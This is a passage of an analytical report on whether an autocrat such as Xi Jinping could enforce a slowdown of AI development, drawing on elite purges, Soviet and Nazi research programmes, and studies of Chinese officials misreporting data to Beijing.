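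Competing bodies have a motive to denounce each other, which could make cheating easier to detect, as in the enforcement game. Greitens's evidence gives some reason for doubt, since divided services often kept information to themselves. But those services were looking for dissidents, which requires the trust of thousands of ordinary people. A rival agency's data centre may be easier to find, because it is a large building that uses a great deal of electricity.

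### Xi Jinping and the purges

In 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit, which had been the clearest formal sign that a leader should leave after ten years. The limit had never applied to the more powerful posts of Party general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Xi began a third term as Party leader in 2022, and observers widely expect him to secure a fourth in 2027, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

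Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) offers a historical explanation of why Xi met so little resistance. Late in life, Mao surrounded himself with people who could not challenge him, including officers with compromised pasts and radical writers with no following in the army. Veterans of the revolution dominated politics after his death, and the younger leaders who rose under them had narrower experience and weaker networks. When Xi took over, few of his colleagues had enough support to stop him. Shih's account supports the first two premises of the argument, although an official too weak to threaten Xi may also be too weak to make a rich province obey.

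The purges of the military leadership have since gone much further than most observers expected. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom Beijing had officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who were missing or had possibly fallen. Xi himself had promoted 35 officers to full general or admiral since 2020, and 29 of them were in one of these two groups. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays from CSIS, a Washington think tank, Taylor Fravel calculated that the purges had affected about 52% of the top 176 posts.

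The most senior victim was Zhang Youxia, a veteran of the 1979 war with Vietnam whose family had long been close to Xi's. The defence ministry announced an investigation of him in January 2026, and by October the Party had expelled him. This left Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, on a commission that normally has seven members. Zhang Shengmin made his career in military discipline and had helped run the purges. In October the Party promoted him to the Politburo at a meeting of the Central Committee, its body of several hundred senior officials. NPR cited a calculation by the analyst Neil Thomas that only 74% of members attended, the lowest rate since Mao's time.

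In November 2026 the purge reached an official more directly involved in AI, when the Party's anti-corruption body began investigating Chen Jining, the Party chief of Shanghai. He had promoted AI and semiconductors as priorities for the city. Chen was the fourth of the 24 Politburo members appointed in 2022 to come under investigation. According to Business Standard's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades*, no leader has purged a Politburo so widely within one term since the years just after the Cultural Revolution.

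### Dominance or insecurity

One reading of these events is that Xi can remove anyone. Former CIA analyst John Culver argued in the CSIS collection that Xi is making the army absolutely subordinate to the Party. In 1989, senior commanders spent weeks resisting the use of troops against the protesters in Beijing, and Culver thought the army would not oppose the leadership that way again. WBJB's *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026) reported that Chen's colleagues in Shanghai declared their "firm support" for the investigation into him.

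The other reading is that Xi sees threats everywhere, including among people he chose. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and another general of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman, which suggests that some people do question it. In Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026), Dennis Wilder, another former CIA analyst, expected Xi to keep removing Zhang's subordinates until he believed Zhang had no influence left in the army.

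Some of the removals may need neither explanation. Shih told the same newspaper that Zhong Shaojun, a close aide whom Xi had sent to watch the military commission for him, probably could not resist the bribes on offer. Thomas Christensen, in the CSIS collection, dismissed the corruption charge against Zhang as a "red herring" because everyone at the top of the army has seen or taken bribes. Analysts disagree about whether Xi considered Zhang a political threat or thought he was too slow to modernise the army, and Christensen suspected that Xi would see little difference between the two. Joseph Torigian, a historian of Chinese elite politics, warned that outsiders can easily invent reasons for a purge once it has happened.

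The strongest statistical argument for dominance comes from Jun Koga Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017). A dictator in danger of a coup has reason to leave powerful people alone, because trying to remove them may provoke one. Sudduth therefore expected dictators to purge when their colleagues were temporarily too weak to respond, and found evidence that they do. On this view, Xi's removal of the country's most senior general without visible resistance is good evidence that he was strong enough to do it. It is much weaker evidence that he felt safe, since a ruler may remove someone while he is strong because he fears that person will be dangerous later.

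The dominance reading matters most for judging whether Xi could order a slowdown. A leader who can imprison the heads of his own army can probably survive the anger of some company founders. Whether he would want to order one depends more on how insecure he is, and the evidence on that is much poorer.

Even basic facts about who has been purged are uncertain. Lin and colleagues covered only the top two ranks because public information about lower ones is limited. They classed officers as possibly purged if they missed meetings they should have attended. One missing theatre commander later reappeared, although Beijing then replaced him. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* noted that the head of the Party's international department had been out of sight since August 2025, and that the Party first confirmed an investigation more than a year later. Observers who have to infer a general's arrest from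 his absence at meetings are unlikely to know what Xi's colleagues say about him in private.

### Do purged officials still carry out orders?

The purges provide some indirect evidence on obedience. Lin and colleagues found that the army could still issue orders, pass them down and carry them out, and that its activity in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea rose in 2025. Acting commanders had filled many of the vacant posts. Complicated operations seem to have suffered more. In 2024 the army launched large exercises around Taiwan within three to four days of an event that angered Beijing. In April 2025, after Xi had purged several of the responsible commanders, the army took 19 days to launch one, and the exercise was smaller and less well organised. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six.

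These are only a few exercises, and Beijing may have had political reasons for the delays. But the difference between simple and complicated orders is relevant to AI. A frightened bureaucracy might quickly carry out a simple order such as "Switch off these data centres". An order that allows small training runs but forbids large ones needs specialists who will use their own judgement to tell the two apart.

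Fear may also make officials' reports to the leader less accurate. Christensen worried that Xi's new generals would report only good news if he had punished their predecessors for being realistic. Vlădescu (2026), in *Epurările lui Xi Jinping blochează aparatul de stat chinez*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report about the same problem among civilian officials. In early 2024 Yi Huiman, then head of the securities regulator, reportedly told Xi that the stock market was falling because the economy was weak and that he did not know how to support it. Yi soon lost his job, and prosecutors later charged him with taking bribes. The account relies on unnamed sources and does not establish that Yi lost his job because of his candour, but other officials may still conclude that he did.

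### The Wagner mutiny

By June 2023, Vladimir Putin had led Russia for more than 23 years and looked as established as any modern autocrat. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, was quarrelling bitterly and publicly with the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, over ammunition and the conduct of the war in Ukraine. Putin let the quarrel continue for months. Wagner had been useful to him because it could fight where he preferred not to send the regular army, and it depended on state money.

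On 10 June the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Putin publicly supported the order, but Prigozhin refused to sign. On 23 and 24 June his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without resistance, and a column set off for Moscow. Wagner shot down several military aircraft on the way. Putin called the mutiny treason and promised to punish it, but few ground forces tried to stop the column. Prigozhin turned it around roughly 200 kilometres from the capital under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later.

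Prigozhin insisted he was marching against the military leadership, not Putin. Whatever he intended, a rivalry between Putin's subordinates became an armed challenge to the state within a day. The trigger was an order from a ministry Prigozhin regarded as his enemy, which would have deprived him of his independent source of power. Many of the other forces Putin might have relied on seem to have waited to see what would happen.

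The Wagner mutiny is evidence that a ruler who tolerates competition among his subordinates cannot always end it safely with an order. But the mutiny failed, Putin stayed in power, and Wagner lost its independence. It is also weak evidence about AI companies, which have no armed forces. The danger is greatest when the order takes away something a subordinate cannot get back. A lab that belonged to an army or a security service would be closer to Wagner's position than one that only sold software.

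### When a ruler can afford a slowdown

An established ruler can survive the ordinary consequences of slowing AI. Investors lose money, provinces miss their growth targets and a few senior officials think he has made a mistake, but none of them can replace him. He can also safely admit later that the order was wrong. But if he secured his position through purges and by dividing the security services, he may have trouble finding out whether anyone is obeying him.

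A contested ruler has more to fear from giving the order. His rivals could accuse him of surrendering to the United States. One of them might also keep a project running in secret, and a security chief with the country's best surveillance model would be a threat to him. The PLA buys and develops AI itself, so its commanders would be among the first suspects. The ruler could protect himself by exempting a lab under his own control. His allies would then face the problem in Svolik's model, because they could not see what the lab was doing and might reasonably take the exemption for a power grab.

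Such a ruler might still welcome a selective slowdown. He could close his rivals' projects, call it a safety measure and move their chips to his own lab. The country would then have fewer labs to police. But work on the most capable model might not slow, and few officials would dare to inspect it.

Even a secure ruler would find a slowdown harder to enforce the longer it lasted. Xi is 73 and would be 79 at the end of a fourth term, and he has named no successor. If a slowdown lasted for years, officials would have to keep enforcing it while positioning themselves for the next leader. Labs could obey for now while looking for a patron who might win the succession.

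Chen's fall should make such patrons harder to rely on, which would help a ruler who wants obedience. According to Vlădescu, Chen had helped develop the talent behind Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Neil Thomas commented in Business Standard that companies can lose influential advocates overnight and that their former connections can bring them under scrutiny. A founder thinking of hiding a training run would have to consider whether the official protecting him would still be in office when the run finished.

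## Archival histories of rival weapons and research bodies under dictators

Joseph Stalin had about as few rivals as any modern ruler. In *Allocation under Dictatorship*, Gregory and Harrison (2005) reviewed historians' findings from the Soviet archives and concluded that nobody challenged him from about 1932 until his death in 1953. Yet in letters held in the same archives, he complained that officials were fulfilling his orders only on paper. The argument that a single ruler's orders will be obeyed should hold for Stalin if it holds for anyone, but his record is mixed.

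In November 1938 Stalin stopped the Great Terror, in which his police had shot hundreds of thousands of people, with a single memorandum. The order was clear, and his officials obeyed it. Yet in 1935 Soviet warship builders had ignored orders from the highest state authority, on the grounds that the orders interfered with military objectives. The police had been killing on Moscow's orders, often to fill quotas, and few of them stood to gain by continuing in secret. The shipbuilders had ships to deliver and could expect trouble if they were late. An AI lab with customers and competitors also has its own reasons to keep working, so its position looks more like that of the shipbuilders.

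### Soviet factories and the ratchet effect

Soviet factory managers routinely deceived Moscow about how much their factories could produce. The American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet émigrés in the West, and in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) he described how managers bargained for low targets and kept a hidden reserve. One reason was the ratchet effect. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's result, so a good year made later targets harder to meet. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, described the conventional view that managers respond by producing less than they could.

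An invented example shows when a manager gains by hiding how much his factory can make. He gets a bonus of 50 for reaching a target of 100 tonnes, plus 1 for every tonne above it. The factory can make 120 tonnes in a good year and 105 in a bad one, and three years in ten are bad. If he makes 120 tonnes this year, he earns 70, but the planners then raise his target to 120 permanently. He can reach that only in good years, so his bonus falls to an average of 35 a year. If he makes exactly 100 tonnes every year, he earns 50 every year. Showing the factory's capacity therefore earns him more over two years (105 against 100), but hiding it earns him more over three (150 against 140).

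Planners could not remove the temptation by promising to leave targets alone, because managers had no reason to believe them. Stalin kept the right to change any plan at any time, and so did everyone below him who had subordinates. Gregory and Harrison report that almost every plan in the ministries' files is marked "draft" or "preliminary". By the time they wrote, searches had found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939.

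The ministries, which were supposed to supervise the factories, also hid information. They gave Gosplan, the state planning commission, modest targets while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories, and they withheld figures, citing national security. To counter this, Stalin made Gosplan responsible for telling him the truth and held others responsible for output, so that Gosplan had less reason to lie. A ruler who wanted to slow AI could sensibly copy this by not placing his inspectors in any agency that also had to deliver growth.

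Honest inspectors still need something to measure. Soviet planners added up different goods at fixed 1926/27 prices so that a factory could not improve its results by charging more. But new products had no 1926/27 price, and factories proposed high ones for them. Harrison (1998) found in *Prices, Planners, and Producers* that the system limited this practice but did not end it. A cap on AI training would also need a unit, most likely the compute a training run uses, and labs would have the same reason to look for work that the unit undercounts.

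Severe penalties did not stop workers under Stalin from breaking labour law. In 1947 workers in eight production ministries left their jobs illegally in almost a third of a million cases. The offence carried prison or the camps and was easy to notice, but the courts convicted fewer than 55,000 people, or 16%. Managers under-reported absences because they needed their workers' goodwill, and rural police and courts sheltered young people who had run away from factories. The courts also convicted many innocent people, including workers whose bus had broken down. Workers who expected punishment whatever they did had less reason to obey.

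The managers of these factories hid capacity because they wanted to produce less than Moscow asked, so many of them would have welcomed an order to slow down. In *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, Harrison (2005) observed that Soviet inventors lobbied strenuously for bigger plans, while factories lost their enthusiasm once they had to put known advances into production. He also found that subordinates' advantage in information was greatest on the frontiers of military science and technology. The factories are good evidence that people under a dictator can hide what they are able to do, but the inventors are the better comparison for what an AI lab would want to do under a slowdown.

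### Germany's uranium groups

Stalin at least tried to hold his officials to one plan, whereas Adolf Hitler often let his compete. *Policracia nacionalsocialista*, the Spanish version of Hüttenberger's 1976 German article, describes the Third Reich as a collection of power centres that often fought and blocked one another, though all were supposedly subordinate to Hitler. Historians call this polycracy. Ian Kershaw's *Working Towards the Führer* (1993), which takes its title from a speech by the Nazi agriculture official Werner Willikens, gives an account of what drove it. In a passage quoted on a University of Oregon web page, Kershaw argued that Hitler's personal style of rule invited radical proposals from below and backed those that suited his broad aims, which produced "ferocious competition" among agencies and individuals.

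Hitler therefore benefited from the rivalry whether or not he planned it. Historians still argue about how far he divided his subordinates on purpose (as in counterbalancing) and how far he disliked settling their disputes. The concept of polycracy is also hard to define. Hachtmann (2018), in *Polykratie*, asked whether its "holders of power" are large blocs such as industry and the army or particular organisations, and how much depended on access to Hitler. Rivalry did not necessarily weaken the state. Schaarschmidt (2017), in *Multi-Level Governance in Hitler's Germany*, rejected the expectation that it hampered administration, because improvised arrangements between national and regional bodies helped to mobilise the country for war.

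In nuclear research the rivalry does seem to have done harm. In April 1939, a few months after German chemists discovered fission, two Göttingen physicists told the research ministry that uranium might be a new source of energy. Abraham Esau, who ran physics at the Reich Research Council, called a meeting of experts and began collecting uranium. The army learned of the possibility separately and pushed his group aside when war broke out. On 16 September its own physicist, Kurt Diebner, organised a meeting that put the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics under the army's ordnance office, according to the Nuclear Museum.

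This was roughly a central decision to merge, and it only partly worked. The post office had its own research money and paid for nuclear work at Manfred von Ardenne's private laboratory in Berlin. Its minister apparently saw no need to give this up. According to the records of the Max Planck Society Archive, Fritz Houtermans, one of von Ardenne's theorists, joined the national measurement institute only in 1943. The army's own project also split between theorists around Werner Heisenberg and experimenters around Diebner, and the two groups competed for uranium and heavy water.

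In 1942 the army concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and it handed the project back to the Research Council. But Diebner kept his group and his reactor experiments at Gottow, near Berlin. From 1943 he was formally under the measurement institute, and he was also deputy to the official in charge of all German nuclear physics, which probably made him hard to overrule. His group and Heisenberg's never pooled their uranium. Timothy Koeth and Miriam Hiebert argued in *Physics Today* in 2019 that Heisenberg's last reactor, which failed to sustain a chain reaction early in 1945, might have come much closer with Diebner's uranium cubes.

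The army's 1942 decision is the closest example here to a slowdown, although the reason was the war, not caution. No group went on to build a bomb in secret. Loyalty probably had little to do with this, since a bomb needed huge factories that no physicist could pay for or hide. An AI lab, by contrast, already owns or rents most of what it needs for its next training run.

### The Moon programme and the engines in storage

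The Soviet attempt to land on the Moon ended with an order to stop. Its leading figure, Sergei Korolev, the country's chief spaceship designer, planned a giant rocket called the N1. He fell out with Valentin Glushko, the chief designer of rocket engines, partly because Glushko favoured toxic propellants that could be stored for long periods, while Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen. Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau had made aircraft engines. Another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, offered the leadership a smaller rocket, the UR-500, to fly around the Moon without landing.

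The contest seems to have continued more because the leaders failed to end it than because they wanted it. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon* recounts that Nikita Khrushchev promised Korolev a full landing programme in March 1964, and that by May Korolev was complaining to Leonid Brezhnev that no support had followed. Korolev also wrote a letter asking for all work on the UR-500 to stop in favour of the N1, according to a history published by NASA. The work continued, and the UR-500 became the Proton, which launched Soviet and Russian spacecraft for decades. A ruler who asked AI labs what to stop could likewise expect them to name their rivals' work.

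Participants later blamed the N1's failure on the quarrel between Korolev and Glushko. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi 2014) lists other problems the project had from the start, including managerial gridlock, technical limits and shortages. RussianSpaceWeb mainly blames inadequate testing, because nobody ran the complete 30-engine first stage on the ground before launch. The memoirs may well give the feud too much weight, since a quarrel between two famous men makes a better story than a missing test stand.

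All four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972. On 21 May 1974 a decree ended the effort, and Dmitry Ustinov, the Party secretary for the defence industry, dismissed the head of Korolev's old bureau. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the replacement was Glushko, by then a fierce critic of the N1. Glushko wanted the project ended, as Ustinov did, and the order held. The bureau launched no more N1s, and workers used pieces of the leftover rockets to build sheds at the launch site. Glushko then began designing large rockets of his own, one of which flew in 1987. Putting a rival in charge is an effective way to close a project but a poor way to slow a whole field, because the rival has his own projects to pursue.

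A well-known story of disobedience concerns the NK-33, an improved engine that Kuznetsov had built for later N1s. In the most dramatic version, told by Smithsonian Magazine, orders came to destroy the remaining engines, and Kuznetsov "risked his neck" by hiding some in an underground store for more than 20 years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they turned out to be in superb condition, and American companies bought them.

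The engines certainly survived, but the order to destroy them is poorly documented. Smithsonian Magazine does not say who gave the order or when, and it quotes no document. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that hundreds of engines were in storage and quoted the space analyst James Oberg, who was struck by how carefully somebody had mothballed them. That care is consistent with a secret rescue, but also with a factory that expected to use the engines again. RussianSpaceWeb, which puts the number in the dozens, adds that the engine's developers kept trying to find a rocket for it after the cancellation. Their interest in the engine could therefore hardly have been a secret, though they might have promoted the design without mentioning the stored engines.

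The story is plausible, and a Soviet archive may yet confirm it. For now it is safer to say only that the launches stopped as ordered and that a large stock of valuable hardware survived the programme, possibly against instructions. Even this weaker claim matters for AI, because a lab could obey an order to stop training and still keep the models it had already trained. Those models are files, which are much easier to store than rocket engines.

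### The network that ministries blocked

Viktor Glushkov, the head of a cybernetics institute in Kiev, wanted to connect the Soviet economy's computers in one national network, OGAS, through which planners could manage production. The army had opposed an earlier idea for a public network because it did not want to share its computers with civilians, according to getAbstract's summary of an essay by the historian Benjamin Peters. Glushkov took his plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970, according to an excerpt from Peters's book in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016).

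Brezhnev and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, had promised their backing, according to the New East Digital Archive, but neither man came. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the network as a threat to his ministry because it would strengthen the Central Statistical Administration. Glushkov later recalled that Garbuzov recommended simpler uses for computers, such as controlling the lights and music in a henhouse to make the hens lay more. The Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" the plan, according to Peters, as quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*. The next year the Party congress endorsed only the expansion of local systems.

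Peters blames "unregulated competition among self-interested institutions", in the words of the publisher's summary at the MIT Press Bookstore. In ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he also faulted the cyberneticians, who struggled to account in their plans for the informal dealings on which the economy ran. His explanation is persuasive, but there are simpler ones. The network would have been enormously expensive. Glushkov expected it to save five times its cost over 15 years, which the Politburo may have thought optimistic. Two leaders also missed the meeting, so presumably they did not care deeply about the plan.

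Nobody disobeyed a firm order, because the leaders never gave one. The case is relevant to an earlier step, when ministries can stop a ruler's half-formed wish from becoming an order. It is also a poor test of rule by one man, because Brezhnev governed much more by consensus than Stalin did or Xi does. Fragmentation obstructed the single large network, as one would expect from Lieberthal's account of China, but ministries kept installing their own computers.

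### Two bomb projects with one overseer

The Soviet atomic project drew on the same economy, with the same secretive ministries and padded plans, and tested a bomb within about four years of becoming a top priority. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history. Before August 1945 the work was small, and Vyacheslav Molotov supervised it with little energy. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police. Beria could take factories, scientists and prison labour from any ministry. Stalin told the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, not to look for cheap solutions. Unusually, Beria could also check his physicists' work against details of the American bomb supplied by Soviet spies. The physicists tested a close copy of that bomb in August 1949.

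China's programme, which the Party remembers as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", began with more open disagreement. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai describe how leaders argued in 1961, during the famine, over whether to halt work on strategic weapons and spend the money elsewhere. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the work, wanted to continue, and Mao agreed. In late 1962 the Party created a 15-member special commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai. Vice-premiers and ministers sat on it together, so they could settle disputes between ministries there. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970.

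Priority was probably the most important difference from the failures. Gregory and Harrison remark that Soviet priorities had to be few to be effective, and a bomb project at the top of a very short list got what its managers requested. Heisenberg and Diebner were dividing a few tonnes of uranium, whereas Kurchatov had uranium mines. Secrecy helped by keeping other officials from interfering, but Soviet ministries used it just as effectively to hide information from Gosplan, so its value depended on who controlled it. An overseer with authority over every ministry involved could settle the kind of quarrels that dragged on for years in the Moon programme. But all these advantages arrived together in both countries, and no bomb project combined Beria's powers with Diebner's budget, so we can't judge how much the single overseer mattered.

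Rivalry also persisted under a single overseer. During the Cultural Revolution, factions inside China's missile ministry fought each other, and in 1968 a mob beat the rocket scientist Yao Tongbin to death. Zhou Enlai had to draw up lists of scientists to protect. In 1955, after Beria's death, the Soviet government founded a second weapons laboratory, partly to compete with the first.

### Orders to build and orders to refrain

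Historians have written at length about these projects because of their spectacular failures or successes. An order that everyone quietly obeyed leaves few records and no memoirs, and a subordinate who deceived his ruler perfectly leaves no evidence. Cases chosen this way can show that something is possible under a dictator and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Some relevant Russian archives, including much of the president's and the security service's, were also still largely closed when Gregory and Harrison wrote.

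The bigger limitation is that most of the orders were orders to build. Stalin didn't have to rely on honest reports to know whether Kurchatov had succeeded, because a test would show whether the bomb worked. If a ruler orders labs not to train a model, officials in the capital may struggle for months to tell an obedient lab from a cheating one. The few orders to stop in these histories worked best where the activity was conspicuous or the state was paying for it. Stalin's Politburo cut planned investment in 1933 and 1937, which it could do by handing out fewer rubles. Beijing would have similar power over data centres that depend on state money, and less over a company that funds itself.

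A ruler might force all his labs into one project under a Chinese Beria and then tell that person to go slowly. The order would be easier to enforce with only one site to watch, but overseers tend to adopt the interests of what they oversee. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the Party's campaign against disloyal managers until Stalin made him minister of heavy industry, and he then became the managers' ardent defender. The head of such a project would also control the most powerful system in the country. When Beria's colleagues arrested him in 1953, one of their charges was that he had approved the first hydrogen bomb test without telling them. The charge deserves some suspicion because they were justifying a coup, but they evidently expected the rest of the leadership to find it believable.

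## Measured compliance of Chinese local officials with central orders

Beijing often orders its provinces to reduce things such as fatal accidents, smog or cryptocurrency mining. Local officials report their own results, which researchers check against data from satellites and automatic sensors and by looking for odd patterns in the figures. These studies are a better guide to everyday obedience than the Soviet and German archives because they cover hundreds of cities rather than a few famous projects, and because many of the orders told people to stop doing something profitable.

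### The promotion tournament

A governor's obedience depends partly on what will earn him his next job. In a promotion tournament, officials of equal rank compete for promotion on measured results, such as economic growth. Beijing could compare the figures and promote the winners without having to watch how each governor ran his province. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) provides the best-known evidence, from a study of China's top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs.

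If governors' promotions still depend on how fast their provinces grow relative to others, an order to slow AI work would badly hurt some governors' chances. A slowdown that reduced growth equally everywhere would leave the ranking unchanged, but this one would hit provinces with large data centres hardest. A governor who secretly let his labs carry on would also move ahead of those who obeyed.

The evidence for the tournament has since weakened considerably. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, examined the ranks of Central Committee members and found no sign that the Party had rewarded strong growth at any of its congresses since the reforms began. Factional ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all mattered. Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024), followed provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020 and also found that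 growth did not help them. They add that researchers who tried to reproduce Li and Zhou's result could not do so after fixing errors in the data. Su and Tao were among those researchers, so this is not independent evidence.

Having worked with the country's paramount leader earlier in their careers did help provincial leaders win promotion. To estimate the effect, Su and Tao compared the same official's prospects before and after the paramount leader changed, since officials can gain or lose a connection when that happens. About one provincial leader in ten wins promotion in a given year, and a connection raised the yearly chance by about 17 percentage points. Their estimate for the effect of economic growth was slightly below zero but imprecise. Given its margin of error, growing one standard deviation faster than average could still have improved a provincial leader's chances by one to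 three percentage points.

*Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (Wiebe, 2021) found no link between economic growth and promotion among the leaders of prefectures, the tier below provinces. Wiebe then reran the main papers that had reported a link and concluded that their results depended on data errors or did not hold up under reasonable changes to the statistical model. Counties may differ, since Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), cited in *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?*, found that performance helped county officials win promotion but not those above them. Su and Tao doubt that the division is so clear, because county leaders also need loyal clients to survive.

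Local officials are more likely to obey an order to slow AI work if promotion depends on patronage than if it depends on competition over growth. A governor who owes his career to Xi has good reason to do what Xi clearly wants, even if his province grows somewhat more slowly as a result. However, only about 10% of the provincial leaders in Su and Tao's data had worked with the paramount leader of their day. Governors may also protect growth for reasons unrelated to promotion. Wiebe mentions the possibility that local governments pursue growth to replace revenue that a 1994 tax reform moved to Beijing. An official who needs tax revenue will be slow to close a company that pays a lot of it, whoever decides his next post.

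### Growth figures and the lights at night

Autocracies tend to exaggerate their economic growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth in 184 countries with satellite records of their lights at night from 1992 to 2013, since lights get brighter as economies grow. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and he estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. By that estimate, an autocracy that grew by 4% could report 5.4%.

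Autocracies may differ from democracies in other ways that affect lighting, but Martínez checked many of these and the gap remained. It was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. His method can't show whether rulers or their provincial officials did the exaggerating. This matters because a ruler whose provinces lie to him may not know the truth and would have trouble enforcing a slowdown, while a ruler who lies to the world knows the truth and would not have that trouble.

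Chinese data suggest that the provinces inflate their figures and that Beijing knows it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, reported that the national statistics bureau has marked down local governments' figures by an average of 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. They thought the correction had become too small, and that official growth between 2008 and 2016 was still about 1.7 percentage points a year too high. Beijing may also discount individual officials' figures. Yi, in *Political Structure and Balance of Power*, compiled career records for 536 prefecture Party secretaries and 583 mayors. Secretaries aged 55, who are close to their last chance of promotion, were the most likely to inflate growth, and they had to report growth 1–1.5% higher than others to get the same reward.

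Discounting reports this way works for growth because every province has some growth and the usual exaggeration is modest. It would be much less useful for an order to slow AI work. If Beijing suspects that one report in ten is false, it has to find out which provinces are lying, and discounting every report by 10% wouldn't identify them.

### Deaths that stop at the ceiling

In 2004 Beijing began giving each province a yearly ceiling for several kinds of accidental death, and officials who exceeded one would find promotion harder. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that in every category of accident, the totals provinces reported clustered just below the ceiling and dropped off sharply above it. If officials had reported honestly, a province with a ceiling of 1,000 would have been about as likely to report 1,005 deaths as 995.

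Some of the improvement may still have been real. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also set safety targets for their city officials, as one would expect if someone was inspecting mines and roads, although the targets also gave those officials more reason to underreport deaths.

Death certificates offer a partial check on the police figures, because doctors, not the police, fill them in. Hu, Baker and Baker (2011) compared road deaths in police figures and death registrations between 2002 and 2007. The death rate in the police figures fell by 27%, but the rate in the death registrations was about twice as high and showed no significant change. The ceilings were introduced after the comparison period began, so they can't explain all of the gap. But a leader in Beijing who read only the police figures would have believed that the roads were getting much safer.

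### Monitors that report straight to Beijing

The clearest measurement of local misreporting concerns air pollution. Cities used to collect and report their own readings, and for years Beijing judged them partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when a pollution index stayed at or below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, found that about half of the cities they studied reported suspiciously few days just above the limit. From 2012 the environment ministry brought in automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing.

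*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution before and after cities switched to automated monitoring, which they did on different days. The air in a city does not become a third dirtier overnight, so a jump in the readings on the day of the switch points to a problem with the old ones. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to inhale) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. In a chart from the American Economic Association, more than 70% of the estimates were positive, which suggests that many cities had been understating their pollution, though only 33 of those estimates were individually statistically significant. The Greenstone team found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with the dirtiest air.

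New equipment could account for part of the jump if it picked up particles that the old equipment missed, but it is less clear why that would happen more in poor cities. The most likely explanation is that officials with the worst results and the least money to improve them had been hiding the most pollution.

Officials kept falsifying air-quality data after monitoring was automated. In 2016 officials in Xi'an got into a monitoring station and stuffed cotton gauze into the air intake, and courts later jailed several of them. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi, the head of the environmental bureau had people tamper with the city's six stations about a hundred times in a year. Still, stuffing gauze into an intake leaves evidence, which falsifying a spreadsheet may not.

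Measured compliance can also depend on who runs the instrument. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) studied Chinese coal power plants, which run the sensors in their own smokestacks. After Beijing tightened the limits on sulphur dioxide in 2014, the sensors showed concentrations falling by about 14%. Satellite readings broadly matched, except around the plants that faced the strictest new limits and so had the most reason to under-report. An AI lab would have similar control over the evidence if Beijing relied on the lab's own logs of what its chips had been doing.

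Once Beijing has a measurement it trusts, local officials work hard to improve the measured result, and often nothing else. In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, He, Wang and Zhang (2020) compared factories just upstream of river monitoring stations with factories just downstream, whose waste the stations couldn't detect. Polluting factories upstream discharged at least 57% less of a key pollutant than those downstream, but the reductions left their productivity at least 24% lower. The gap appeared only after Beijing tied officials' promotion to water readings, and it was largest where the local leader was still young enough to be promoted.

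This is some of the best evidence that Chinese officials will impose heavy costs on local industry when Beijing wants them to. It is also in some tension with the failed replications, since these officials evidently believed that measured results affected their careers. Perhaps missing a firm target hurts an official's career more than fast growth helps it. An order to slow AI work could take the form of such a target, and officials would then presumably enforce it only at the data centres Beijing could see.

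### Why obedience fades after a campaign

When ordinary supervision fails, Beijing often turns to a short enforcement campaign. Inspectors arrive from outside the province, local leaders drop other work, and a few people lose their jobs as an example. For the 2008 Olympics, the authorities closed factories around Beijing and kept half the city's cars off the roads each day. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2013) found in *The Promise of Beijing* that the air improved during and after the Games, but that 60% of the gain had disappeared by the end of October 2009.

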